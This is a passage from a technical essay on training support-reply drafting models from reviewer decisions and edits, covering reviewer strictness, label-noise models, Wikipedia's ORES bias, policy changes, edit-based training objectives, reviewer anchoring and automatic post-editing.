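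Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of the variation in scores came from strictness. They split each score into three parts:

score = shared view of the paper's quality + reviewer's usual strictness + reviewer's opinion of this paper

Across about 6,000 scores, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Strictness accounted for only about 16% of the variance between reviewers of the same paper (0.24 of 1.51), so correcting for it would leave most of the disagreement. Because each reviewer scored a paper only once, the last part mixes passing moods with lasting preferences. A desk could separate the two by giving a reviewer the same 100 drafts again a month later. If she changes her mind about as often as she disagrees with her colleagues, most of the disagreement probably comes from reviewers' own inconsistency.

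High agreement between reviewers wouldn't show that their decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting their references.

### When strictness looks like risk

Suppose the shop sends every refund reply to one reviewer and every delivery reply to another. On both topics, one draft in ten has a fault. These illustrative figures show what the log would contain:

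| | Refund replies, strict reviewer | Delivery replies, lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty drafts rejected, of 100 | 92 | 41 |
| Sound drafts rejected, of 900 | 108 | 9 |
| Rejection rate | 20% | 5% |

A classifier trained on this log will score refund replies at about 0.20 and delivery replies at about 0.05. If the desk then reviews only replies that score above 0.10, staff will read every refund reply and no delivery replies, although both kinds are equally likely to be faulty.

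Testing the classifier on later records won't expose the error, because the same two people made those decisions. Adding the reviewer's name as an input doesn't help either, because the name and the topic always go together. The log is equally consistent with refunds being risky and with their reviewer being strict.

Randomly assigning drafts to reviewers separates the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the topic. If each reviewer gets 100 draft replies about refunds and 100 about delivery, the strict one will reject about 20 on each topic and the lenient one about five, which shows that the gap comes from the reviewers. These samples are large enough to reveal a gap of 15 percentage points between reviewers, but they leave the difference between topics uncertain by about six points in either direction.

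When different reviewers handle the same kinds of drafts, the reviewer's name becomes a useful input. The developer includes it in training, then scores every new draft as if one chosen reviewer, or an average of all reviewers, were going to see it. A team with a refund specialist may not want to give her work to others, but assigning even one draft in ten at random would provide some overlap.

Having both reviewers judge the same drafts is more efficient, because any difference in their decisions must come from the reviewers. It also shows which drafts they disagree on. But neither method shows who is right. The strict reviewer caught more than twice as many faults as her colleague but also rejected 12 times as many sound drafts.

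### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

The Dawid–Skene statistical model estimates reviewers' error rates and the true labels together. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, explains that the model combines how common each true label is with a table for each reviewer, called a confusion matrix, that gives the chance of each decision for each true label. With only two labels, the table reduces to the detection rate and the rate of rejecting sound drafts.

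The calculation repeats a few steps:

1. Estimate each draft's chance of a fault from the share of reviewers who rejected it.
2. Use those estimates as provisional labels to work out the overall fault rate and each reviewer's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate each draft's chance of a fault, giving more weight to more accurate reviewers.
4. Return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

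For step 3, suppose the method has arrived at the error rates in the table above and a fault rate of 10%. If both reviewers judge the same 1,000 drafts, the results should look like this:

| Decisions | Drafts | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 39 | 97% |
| Only the strict reviewer rejects | 161 | 34% |
| Only the lenient reviewer rejects | 11 | 29% |
| Both approve | 789 | 0.6% |

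The first figure comes from comparing two probabilities. The probability that a draft is faulty and gets two rejections is 0.10 × 0.92 × 0.41 = 0.0377, and the probability that it is sound and gets two rejections is 0.90 × 0.12 × 0.01 = 0.0011. A draft with two rejections therefore has a 97% chance of being faulty. A developer can train the classifier on these probabilities instead of putting the 172 disputed drafts into one category.

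The method needs overlapping reviews because otherwise there are too many unknowns. If the strict reviewer is the only person who sees refund replies, the desk knows only her 20% rejection rate. She could be catching every fault and wrongly rejecting 11% of sound drafts, or rejecting one draft in five at random.

Two reviewers who share drafts aren't enough to estimate the fault rate and each reviewer's error rates. Their decisions form four patterns, which provide three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (the fault rate and two error rates for each reviewer). Three reviewers produce eight patterns, which provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, and that is usually enough to estimate them. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* uses the joint answers of pairs of annotators, which suits a team where different reviewers share different drafts.

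Even then, the decisions fit a reversed answer equally well, in which 90% of drafts are faulty and reviewers mostly reject the sound ones. *BayesPath* (2026), which adapts the method to an AI system that examines tissue slides, notes that votes alone can't distinguish the two answers, and uses an earlier estimate for each slide to do so. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models in this way and started the calculation from 400 human labels. A desk could use drafts with planted faults for the same purpose.

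*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the model's main assumptions, which are that each reviewer behaves the same way throughout and that reviewers' errors are independent once the true label is given. If a draft misquotes a warranty term that no reviewer can check, all three reviewers will approve it, which violates the second assumption. The model will then count their agreement as strong evidence that the draft is sound. The model also gives each reviewer one set of error rates for every topic, so it can't represent someone who is harsh only on refunds unless the developer fits it to each topic separately.

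Adding two more reviews to each of 300 drafts would take eight hours at 48 seconds per review. About 30 of those drafts would have a fault, and only about three would have a serious one, so the estimated detection rates would be rough. The desk can learn more in the same time by choosing more high-scoring drafts for shared review and weighting the results, as it would in a random audit.

### When each draft has only one reviewer

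Most review teams can get a second opinion on only a few decisions. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a classifier can identify unreliable users when each item gets feedback from only one person. One of its examples is a support team with a shared mailbox, where software sorts incoming emails and each email goes to one person.

One study gave every user a trust score, which was the share of the user's labels that agreed with the classifier's. The classifier then learned only from users whose scores were above a fixed cut-off or above the average. The experiments used simulated users on a collection of newsgroup emails and a collection of news articles. Reliable users always gave the right category, noisy users chose one at random, and confused users consistently mixed up certain categories.

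In a team of five, one noisy user, whose random errors were spread over all the categories, had almost no effect, even without filtering by trust score. One confused user did substantial damage, because the classifier learned a false rule from that user's consistent mistake. Filtering repaired the damage completely on the news articles but only partly on the emails. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that early errors by the classifier made some reliable users look untrustworthy, and that filtering then removed their corrections in later rounds. Occasionally, results were worse with filtering than without it.

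This would be a bigger problem for an approval classifier, because most drafts are sound. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty and the shop's classifier predicts approval for everything. A reviewer who approves every draft will agree with it 100% of the time, while one who correctly rejects the faulty drafts will agree only 90% of the time. A filter that removes reviewers with below-average agreement would discard the careful reviewer and keep the careless one. The simulation avoided this problem partly by training the classifier on correct labels before any feedback arrived.

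A low trust score is still a good reason to look at a reviewer's decisions. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that a confused user might be a new employee who has misunderstood a label and needs better instructions. A desk could have a colleague check 30 of the disputed drafts before removing anyone's decisions from the training data.

### Bias against new and unregistered editors

Wikipedia has long used models that learn from reviewers who know who wrote the text. Edits appear immediately, and volunteers called patrollers look for damaging ones and revert them, restoring the earlier version. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, note that moderators often treat the lack of an account or profile page as a sign that someone will cause problems. A revert can therefore depend on who made the edit as well as on what it changed.

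A revert isn't always a rejection. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examined 16,381 newcomers' edits that Wikipedia had tagged as reverted and found that the newcomers had undone some of their own edits, mostly to correct small mistakes or remove tests. The tag doesn't record who made the revert, so the researchers had to search each page's history.

Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, describe a way to get labels that depend less on who made the edit. The team behind ORES, a service that scored Wikipedia edits, asked volunteers to label samples of edits in an interface that hid the editor's identity. The volunteers also distinguished damaging edits from edits made in bad faith, because a newcomer's honest mistake calls for a different response from vandalism. Halfaker and Geiger acknowledge that hiding the editor's identity does not address bias against certain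 kinds of content.

A model can still use the author's status as a shortcut. Soon after launch, users complained that ORES was biased against unregistered editors. The team rescored a set of test edits as if unregistered editors had made them all, then as if newly registered editors had. The model in use at the time, a simple linear one, flagged nearly every edit as damaging in both cases. A newer type, built from many small decision trees, could still separate good edits from bad ones. In one example, the estimated chance of damage was 6.1% if the editor was registered and 8.8% if not.

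The shop could run the same test by changing only the age of the customer's account in the context. If the score rises sharply for new accounts, the classifier is relying on the customer more than on the reply. This test covers only the details someone thinks of changing. Patrollers on Italian Wikipedia found a different problem by collecting wrongly flagged edits and sorting them into groups. The model treated the Italian word "ha", which means "has", as English laughter.

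Showing a model's scores to reviewers can also change their decisions. TeBlunthuis and colleagues estimated the effect of flagging edits on Wikipedia and found that patrollers reverted flagged edits more often, especially those by established editors. This may have made patrolling fairer, because patrollers relied less on an author's reputation. Other editors were also less likely to undo a revert if the edit had a flag, perhaps because these reverts were better decisions or because people deferred to the flag. A desk therefore has reason to record whether the reviewer saw the score, since otherwise the next classifier may learn from decisions that the previous one influenced.

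Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, now also uses models that estimate how likely an edit is to be reverted. Wikimedia Phabricator lists one that works in any language, a multilingual one, and one for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. A project on Phabricator aims to bring revert-risk filters to Wikipedias that lack the older damaging and good-faith models. If the training labels are ordinary reverts, they come from people who could see who wrote each edit, so the new models can learn the old bias from the labels.

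Wikimedia's draft description, *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, warned that the language-agnostic model might be biased against new and unregistered editors. It recommended the slower multilingual model for anonymous edits in the 47 languages that model covers. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) explains that earlier models relied mainly on facts about the user and had few measures of what an edit changed, and that better measures of content have made newer models more accurate and fairer to anonymous users. It also cites evidence that newcomers whose edits are reverted are less likely to stay, so unfair reverts can leave Wikipedia with fewer editors in the future.

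### When the policy changes

A change of policy can immediately make previously correct decisions wrong. In the earlier example, the shop decides in March that customers must pay the return postage on damaged clearance goods. Suppose that over the previous 50 weeks, reviewers had handled 1,000 draft replies about this postage, approving the 900 that said the shop would pay and editing the 100 that said the customer would. In the four weeks since the change, they have edited 40 drafts that said the shop would pay and approved 40 that said the customer would.

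The developer can leave the old records alone, give them less weight as they age, remove the affected ones or relabel them. The table shows the score that a classifier would learn for each statement, if it predicts the chance that a reviewer will change the draft:

| Treatment of old records | "The shop pays" (now wrong) | "The customer pays" (now right) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them unchanged | 4% | 71% |
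| Halve their weight every four weeks | 36% | 17% |
| Remove the affected records | 100% | 0% |
| Relabel the affected records | 100% | 0% |

Down-weighting is the easiest remedy, because the developer doesn't need to know what changed. But it applies to every record, including ones that are still correct, such as those about lamps and late parcels. At this rate of decay, the 54 weeks of records carry the same total weight as about six weeks of new ones. A hundred serious faults spread over the year would count as about 12.

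Removing the affected records preserves everything else but leaves only 80 examples of clearance replies. Relabelling keeps all 1,080 but takes more care. A program can find the sentence about postage in each draft, but it can't simply reverse the labels, because a draft in which the reviewer also corrected the delivery date would still need an edit under the new policy. Saved edit pairs show whether the reviewer changed anything else. Checking all 100 edited drafts by hand would take 80 minutes.

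When relabelling records, the program marks as faulty every draft that states the old rule, whereas reviewers making ordinary decisions miss some faults. The classifier will therefore score this fault higher than an equally serious one it learned from ordinary decisions, and the desk should allow for this when it sets thresholds.

Both removal and relabelling rely on the policy stored in each record. With the stored policy, the developer can also use each affected draft twice, once with the old policy and label and once with the new ones. These pairs give the classifier examples of a changing policy, which ordinary records lack.

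Some changes in standards have no date or written rule. Halfaker and Geiger note that Wikipedia's article-quality grades can change in meaning over time, even when the scale doesn't. A desk can look for such changes by mixing 100 old drafts, with their original context, into the queue every few months. If staff originally rejected 10 of them and now reject 20, their standards have probably become stricter. If the rejection rate rises only for new drafts, the drafts have probably got worse. Down-weighting is more useful for gradual changes in standards, because there is no particular clause to search for.

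## What an edit teaches a model

An approval or a rejection gives a developer one judgment of a draft. An edit also gives the text the reviewer sent instead, so pairs of drafts and edited versions are the most detailed labels in the log. But a reviewer may correct only some of the draft's problems, and may keep sentences they would never have written themselves. How much this matters depends on which part of the pair the developer trains on.

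### Three signals in one reply

The edit pair for the lamp reply provides the three training signals introduced earlier: the final text as an example, the preference for it over the draft, and the size of the edit. Misra and colleagues give a training objective for each. In slightly simplified notation, x is the context, y is the draft and y′ is the final text. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes y in context x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the original model.

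For imitation, training maximizes the average, over all edit pairs, of:

ln π(y′ | x)

If the model writes "We pay the postage" with a probability of 0.30, the logarithm is −1.20. Raising the probability to 0.60 improves the logarithm to −0.51. The draft doesn't appear in the formula, so a developer could use the same method on replies that staff wrote from scratch.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for learning from preference pairs, uses both texts. It maximizes the average of:

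ln σ( β ln[π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from the original. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ is 0.5. If training lowers the probability of "customer pays" from 60% to 30% and raises that of "shop pays" from 30% to 60%, σ rises to 0.67 with β at 0.5.

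The formula depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the share for the final text falls from 30% to 15% while the share for the draft falls from 60% to 7.5%, σ is again 0.67. The model now writes something else about postage in 77.5% of its replies, up from 10%, and the pair contains no information about whether those replies are good.

Learning from cost starts with the edit distance c, the number of words changed, which is 8 for the lamp reply. The developer trains a separate model, f, to predict this number from the context and the draft, by minimizing the average of (f(x, y) − c)². The drafting model then writes new replies to the stored contexts, and training minimizes the average of:

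f(x, y) + β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here y is one of the new replies, and the last term penalises drift from the original model. Predictions may be badly wrong for replies unlike any in the log, so in their theory Misra and colleagues replace f with the highest cost consistent with the data. That cost is impractical to calculate in general, and they analysed this method without testing it.

A developer can also add the imitation objective, multiplied by a weight λ, to the preference objective. In the example where both probabilities fell, the imitation term drops from −1.20 to −1.90. The combined objective therefore rates that outcome as worse than the intended one, while the preference objective alone gives both the same value.

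### What the guarantees assume

Misra and colleagues prove how close each method gets to an ideal model, given enough edits. In these proofs, the ideal model is the one whose replies need the least editing, after allowing for the penalty for drifting. If reviewers never correct a misquoted warranty term, that mistake adds nothing to the editing counted, so the ideal model may keep making it.

The proofs for imitation and preference training assume that reviewers tend to edit towards better replies. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a reviewer turns y into y′, and let π* be the ideal model. The assumption, called the balance equation, is:

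q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

If the ideal model would write "We pay the postage" nine times as often as the opposite, reviewers must correct drafts in that direction nine times as often as in reverse. For instance, they might change 45% of the drafts that say the opposite and 5% of the drafts that say "We pay the postage". This allows reviewers to sometimes make a draft worse. They must also have at least some minimum chance, γ, of producing the best reply from any draft.

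When γ is small, imitation works less well because the model learns from reviewers' final texts, most of which are still some way from ideal. Misra and colleagues prove that editing shrinks the gap between the drafting model and the ideal one to at most 1 − γ times its original size. They measure the gap from 0, for identical models, to 1, for models that never write the same reply. If the gap is 0.60 and γ is 0.8, editing leaves a gap of at most 0.12. If γ is 0.1, the gap could still be 0.54. More edit pairs help the model imitate the final texts more exactly but don't improve those texts. For the subtle warranty faults that reviewers caught 1.4% of the time, γ can't be higher than 0.014, so the proof guarantees almost no improvement.

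Suppose that 100 drafts about damaged goods all misstate the postage and all lack an apology. Hurried reviewers correct the postage in 50 of them and add an apology to the other 50. Only half of the final texts get the postage right, so a model that imitates them perfectly will get it right half the time. Preference training works better with these edits because every change to the postage sentence was from wrong to right, so the pairs consistently favour the correct rule. This is why the guarantee for preference training doesn't depend on γ.

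It depends on coverage instead. A pair compares two texts, but training on it can also change the probability of replies that appear in no pair, like the 77.5% in the example above. The guarantee requires that any misjudgment the new model makes about the replies it is likely to write also shows up on the replies in the log. A log of mostly corrected postage sentences might not show what the model has started to write about refunds.

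Learning from the size of edits requires an original model that already writes ideal replies fairly often. If there is only one ideal reply and the original model writes it 1% of the time, the guarantee requires up to about 50 times as many edits as it would if the model wrote that reply half the time.

The gains from partial edits can still accumulate if reviewers keep editing. The developer trains on the final texts, deploys the new model, collects edits of its better drafts and trains again. With γ at 0.5, each round halves the gap, although the proof requires about four times as many edits in each round as in the one before. An old log can't replace these rounds because it contains only edits of the old model's drafts.

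### The earlier theory of improved answers

The idea that feedback need only be better than the system's answer is older than today's language models. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems such as search engines, where a user's clicks suggest a better order for the results but seldom the best one. They measure feedback by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. With U for the usefulness of an answer, y′ for the user's improved version and y* for the best possible answer, the condition is:

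U(y′) − U(y) ≥ α [U(y*) − U(y)] − ξ

If a draft is worth 40 points, the best reply 100 and the final text 55, the reviewer has made a quarter of the possible improvement, so α is 0.25. The allowance ξ covers edits that fall short of α, including edits that make the reply worse.

Their simplest algorithm describes each answer with a list of features and gives each feature a weight. After every edit, it adds the features of the improved answer to the weights and subtracts those of the original. For the lamp reply, the weights for "shop pays postage" and "mentions a replacement" would each rise by one, and the weight for "customer pays postage" would fall by one. The weight for "30 days to return" would stay the same because it appears in both answers.

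After T rounds, the average loss of usefulness compared with always giving the best answer is at most:

(average of ξ) / α + constant / (α √T)

Small improvements are therefore enough, but they slow learning. By this bound, learning from a reviewer with an α of 0.25 would take 16 times as many rounds as learning from one who always wrote the best reply. Edits that make replies worse do more lasting damage, because if such edits continue at the same rate, the part of the bound that contains ξ never shrinks.

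Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the main assumption on searches by 16 students who used Google to answer ten questions. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list, then used relevance rankings by five assessors to compare the new order with the original. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The feedback remained accurate even when students saw the top ten results in reverse order.

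*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory of coactive learning to language models and edited text. It treats an edited text as an improvement, but typically not as an ideal answer, and reports that its algorithm works even when the feedback is weak and noisy.

### Tests with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested imitation, preference training and the combined objective on writing summaries and emails, two tasks adapted from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues' *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the drafts, and a larger one, Qwen 3 32B, stood in for the human editor. The editor had a list of preferences for each type of source article, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The drafting model did not have access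 to these lists.

The training data contained 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each of two simulated editors. A thorough editor applied every preference on the list, while a partial editor picked some of them each time. The test used 200 articles per task, always with the thorough editor. The score is the number of changes divided by the length of the draft, so 0.95 means 95 changes per 100 words:

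| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, training a model to imitate thorough edits cut editing by more than 40%, while training it to imitate partial edits cut editing by almost nothing, as the theory predicts. On emails, imitation's results differed much less between the two editors. Preference training on emails gave the same result with either editor, which also fits the theory.

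Yet preference training on thorough edits made summaries worse than no training at all. Misra and colleagues found that models trained with DPO or the combined objective tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring any method. A fall in the probability of both texts, as in the postage example, may partly explain this. It would also help explain why adding imitation made such a difference on summaries.

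The combined objective isn't a safe default, though. A model trained with it on partial email edits scored within 0.01 of the model without that training. Misra and colleagues suspect that the weight λ was the cause. They chose it by checking how well each model predicted 200 other edits, but a model that predicts edits well doesn't necessarily write drafts that need few of them.

The bandit in the last row is an algorithm that chooses among the three trained models while people are using them. Before each draft, it calculates a score for every model and uses the one with the lowest:

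average edit distance so far − a √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of the current draft, n is how many times the bandit has used that model, and a sets how much it explores. Suppose a is 10 and t is 104. A model with an average of 20 changed words over 100 drafts scores 17.8, and one with an average of 25 over four drafts scores 14.2. The bandit tries the second model again, despite its worse average, because it has the lower score and four drafts are too few to rule it out.

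In the table, the bandit is at most 0.08 behind the best method in any column, while the combined objective is up to 0.15 behind. Misra and colleagues report almost equal worst-case figures for the two, 0.159 and 0.161, perhaps because they found the worst case in each run before averaging. The bandit also has to use weaker models to compare them, so it does worse than the best model whenever one model is always ahead. At a support desk, it would learn only from drafts that a person reviewed.

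The main trends held when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, made the edits in the test. But both models edited according to written lists of stylistic preferences, whereas the important edit in the lamp reply corrects a fact. The experiments therefore don't show whether training on edits would make a model state the postage policy correctly more often. Misra and colleagues suggest a study with human users.

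### Storing the lesson in words

Gao and colleagues' own method leaves the drafting model unchanged. It turns each edit into a short description of what the user seems to want, then adds the relevant descriptions to the model's instructions:

1. When a new context arrives, the system finds the most similar past contexts, up to five of them, and the preferences stored with them.
2. A language model merges those preferences into one description.
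3. The drafting model writes a reply with that description in its instructions, and the user edits it.
4. If the user changed very little, the system stores the description it had just used.
5. Otherwise, a language model compares the draft with the final text and writes a new description that would explain the edit.

Without the fourth step, a language model would treat a draft the user left unedited as evidence that the user had no preferences, when the draft had in fact satisfied them.

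Gao and colleagues tested this over 200 rounds for each task, with GPT-4 as both the writer and the user. When simply asked to edit, GPT-4 changed even replies that already met its preferences, so the team had it first check whether a reply needed editing. The best version of the method reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. A model that received the true preferences from the start reduced it by 86% and 94%.

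Most of the benefit came from keeping preferences for different contexts separate. When the system inferred a single description of the user's preferences from all past edits, its summaries needed more editing than when it learned nothing, because a user who wants bullet points for an encyclopedia article may want a story for a child. Showing the drafting model similar past edits, without describing them in words, reduced editing of summaries by about 20% but barely helped with emails.

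However, the descriptions were often wrong. In the version whose summaries needed the least editing, the description was closest to the true preference for that type of article only 48% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a small check, three people edited 20 summaries according to stated preferences. They left 60% unchanged when the system had inferred the preferences and 77% when it had been given the true ones.

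Stored descriptions are useful to a support desk because they are as easy to update as any written rule. After the lamp edit, the system might store "The shop pays return postage on damaged goods", and a manager could later add the exception for clearance goods. The manager should also check for bad lessons, because the system could infer from the same edit that replies about damaged goods should promise a replacement tomorrow.

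### The pull of the draft

Reviewers who start from a draft tend to keep much of it. This weakens the assumption made so far, that the final text is what the reviewer wanted or at least a step towards it. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' replies written with and without a draft. Six radiation oncologists first answered invented questions from cancer patients in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

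| | Written by hand | GPT-4 draft | Draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 34 words | 169 words | 160 words |
| Agreement between doctors on content (kappa) | 0.10 | – | 0.52 |

The content changed as well as the length. Chen and colleagues sorted the content into ten categories and found no significant difference between the drafts and the edited replies, but both differed clearly from the handwritten ones. Doctors writing by hand were more likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what they themselves would do next, while the drafts more often included general education and advice on self-care. Chen and colleagues conclude that doctors may be adopting the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own.

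The edited replies weren't necessarily worse, since a busy doctor may write 34 words for lack of time and be glad of a fuller answer. But the doctors also judged that about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, mostly because they got the urgency of the problem wrong or failed to convey it. The drafts were also less likely than doctors writing on their own to tell a patient to come in, so it is worrying for doctors to follow the drafts on this.

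The increase in agreement is weak evidence of quality, because the doctors may have kept the same sentences from the draft. Two approvals of the same draft are weak evidence for a similar reason.

The pull affects the three training signals differently. Imitation is affected most, because if a reviewer changes ten words of a 160-word draft, the model learns from the other 150 as if the reviewer had chosen them. Preference training is affected less, because the unchanged words appear in both the draft and the edited version, so their effects largely cancel. But the pair still doesn't include the 34-word reply that the reviewer might have written alone.

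Edit distance gives good scores to drafts that reviewers merely tolerate. On average, the doctors shortened the drafts by nine words. Cutting a 169-word draft to 34 words would have taken at least 135 deletions. If reviewers accept whatever length they are given, long and short drafts will both have low edit distances, and the log won't show which length the reviewers would have preferred.

A desk can measure a draft's pull on reviewers by giving them different drafts for the same questions. Suppose half the reviewers get 60-word drafts and the other half get 160-word drafts, and their final texts average 62 and 150 words. Editing has only reduced the difference from 100 words to 88, so the length of the final texts mostly reflects the draft. The desk can run the same test on content, such as whether the draft offers a refund or a replacement. It could also ask staff to answer a random sample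 of customers before seeing a draft, to find out what they write without one.

Edit pairs also leave out drafts that people didn't use. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* studied 27 healthcare providers over eight months, and they used only 17.5% of 7,605 drafted replies to patients. The share rose to 35.8% after nurses joined. If the providers mostly used drafts that were already close to what they wanted, training on the edit pairs would teach the model little about its worst drafts. When someone ignores a draft and writes their own reply, the desk should save both texts. If the writer never read the draft, it didn't influence their reply. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* notes that researchers had not yet compared drafts with final replies in detail, so it is still uncertain how much drafts influence replies in everyday use.

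### Marking faults instead of rewriting them

A reviewer can also point out what is wrong and leave the rewriting to a model. In CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long answers and chose reasons from a list. The model that wrote each answer then rewrote its disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each version and the one before it formed a preference pair, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs.

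At the shop, a reviewer would highlight "Please pay the return postage" and choose "wrong policy", and the model would rewrite the sentence using the policy in its context. Someone would still have to check the new sentence before it went to the customer.

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on different kinds of pairs and had four people compare the resulting models' answers to 40 prompts. They summarized the comparisons as Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise when a model wins:

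| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Imitation of the fully rewritten answers | 1377 |
| Ordinary choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 1525 |
| Original answer and full rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1634 |

On the usual Elo scale, the model trained on every step would win about 73% of comparisons with the model trained on ordinary choices. Its small lead over the model trained on full rewrites could be chance, so the gain seems to come mainly from comparing an answer with its own corrected version. The tests are small, and training by imitation might have done better with more than 277 examples.

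Small edits also caused trouble for preference training. DPO training on single-step rewrites sometimes broke the model completely, and CH-Wang and colleagues used a variant better suited to pairs of similar texts. They add that a partly edited version may not be an improvement, because correcting one passage can leave it inconsistent with the next. If the lamp reply said "We pay the postage" but still told the customer to buy a stamp, it might confuse her more than the original.

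In their study, marking added only 9% to the time annotators took to compare two answers, raising it from 419 seconds to 455. But they spent most of that time reading long answers to hard questions. The extra 18 seconds per answer would lengthen a 48-second review at the support desk by more than a third, though shorter replies would probably need fewer marks.

Like edits, marks leave some doubt about untouched text. A passage without a mark may be fine, or the annotator may have passed over it. The annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same passages, but CH-Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean they disagreed, because nobody had asked them to mark everything good or bad. Marks of approval would help to separate text that reviewers want from text they only tolerate, but the annotators made only about one for every two answers, and almost five marks of dislike per answer.

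## Models that rewrite drafts

In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model that wrote each answer also rewrote the passages that annotators disliked. A support desk can use a separate model, the rewriter, to revise drafts. Unlike the drafting model, the rewriter receives the draft as well as the context, so it estimates P(y′ | x, y). For the lamp reply, it should correct the sentence about postage and leave the rest unchanged.

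Retraining the drafting model gives the desk a simpler system to run than adding a rewriter, because one model then writes a better reply in one step. But a desk that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to retrain it. Unlike retraining, a rewriter also makes corrections visible, because software can highlight the differences between the original draft and the rewritten one.

Running a second model to rewrite each draft adds a delay. If each model takes four seconds, a customer in a live chat waits eight, though nobody would notice this in an email. A rewriter also learns to correct the faults of one drafting model. If the supplier replaces that model, the new drafts may not contain the faults the rewriter was trained to correct.

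### Learning when to leave a draft alone

The training data are triples of context, draft and final text. If reviewers approve 800 of 1,000 drafts unchanged, edit 170 and reject 30, the log contains 970 triples, and the draft and final text are identical in 800 of them. A rejected draft has a final text only if the reviewer wrote a new reply. That reply is a good example for the drafting model, but it would teach the rewriter to discard the draft.

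The 800 unchanged drafts are useful training data even though they contain no corrections. If a developer leaves them out, every final text in the training data differs from its draft, and the rewriter learns to always change something. Given a correct reply about a delivery date, it will reword the reply or change the date.

The proportion matters too. Take a kind of draft that reviewers edit 20% of the time. If the developer keeps every edit but only one approval in four, edits make up half of the examples:

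0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5

The rewriter will then change such drafts far too often.

Keeping all the approvals also has a drawback, because a rewriter that copies every draft would match the final text in 82% of the 970 triples. *UdS Submission for the WMT 19 Automatic Post-Editing Task* (2019) describes this problem in machine translation, where the drafts had become so good that only a small part of the training data consisted of real corrections. The developer should therefore report both the share of faulty drafts that the rewriter repairs and the share of sound drafts that it damages. The developer must first remove approvals made by timeout or in bulk from the data.

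### Ten years of correcting machine translation

Translators often correct a machine's translation, a practice called post-editing. Automatic post-editing gives this work to a second model, and it has the longest public record of any kind of rewriter. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has run competitions in it since 2015. According to WMT's *Shared Task* page, the aim is to learn from human corrections how to correct the output of an unknown translation system that nobody can modify. A desk that rents its drafting model is in the same position. *CUNI System for WMT16 Automatic Post-Editing and Multimodal Translation Tasks* (2016) reports that the 2016 competition supplied 12,000 training triples.

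The usual measure is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER:

HTER = edits needed to turn the draft into the final text / words in the final text

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a group of words. The lamp reply needed eight edits and the final text has 18 words, so its HTER is 44%. "Human-targeted" means that a person made the final text by editing this draft. A translator working from scratch might choose different words, so a good draft would appear to need many edits.

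HTER also depends on who does the editing. *DivEMT* (2022) found large gaps between individual translators as well as between languages. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), experts in language technology averaged more than ten points higher than translators, possibly because translators know and follow the post-editing guidelines. If a desk's HTER falls after a change of staff, its drafts haven't necessarily improved.

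Every WMT entry competes with a "do-nothing" baseline that leaves each translation unchanged. This baseline can be hard to beat. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) lists a 2015 entry whose corrected translations needed 23.2 edits per 100 words, while the untouched translations needed 22.9.

A year later, *Log-linear Combinations of Monolingual and Bilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2016) compared models with different inputs:

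| Input to the model | Edits still needed per 100 words |
|---|---|
| No model (translation left unchanged) | 25.1 |
| Original sentence only | 31.4 |
| Machine translation only | 23.2 |
| Both | 22.4 |

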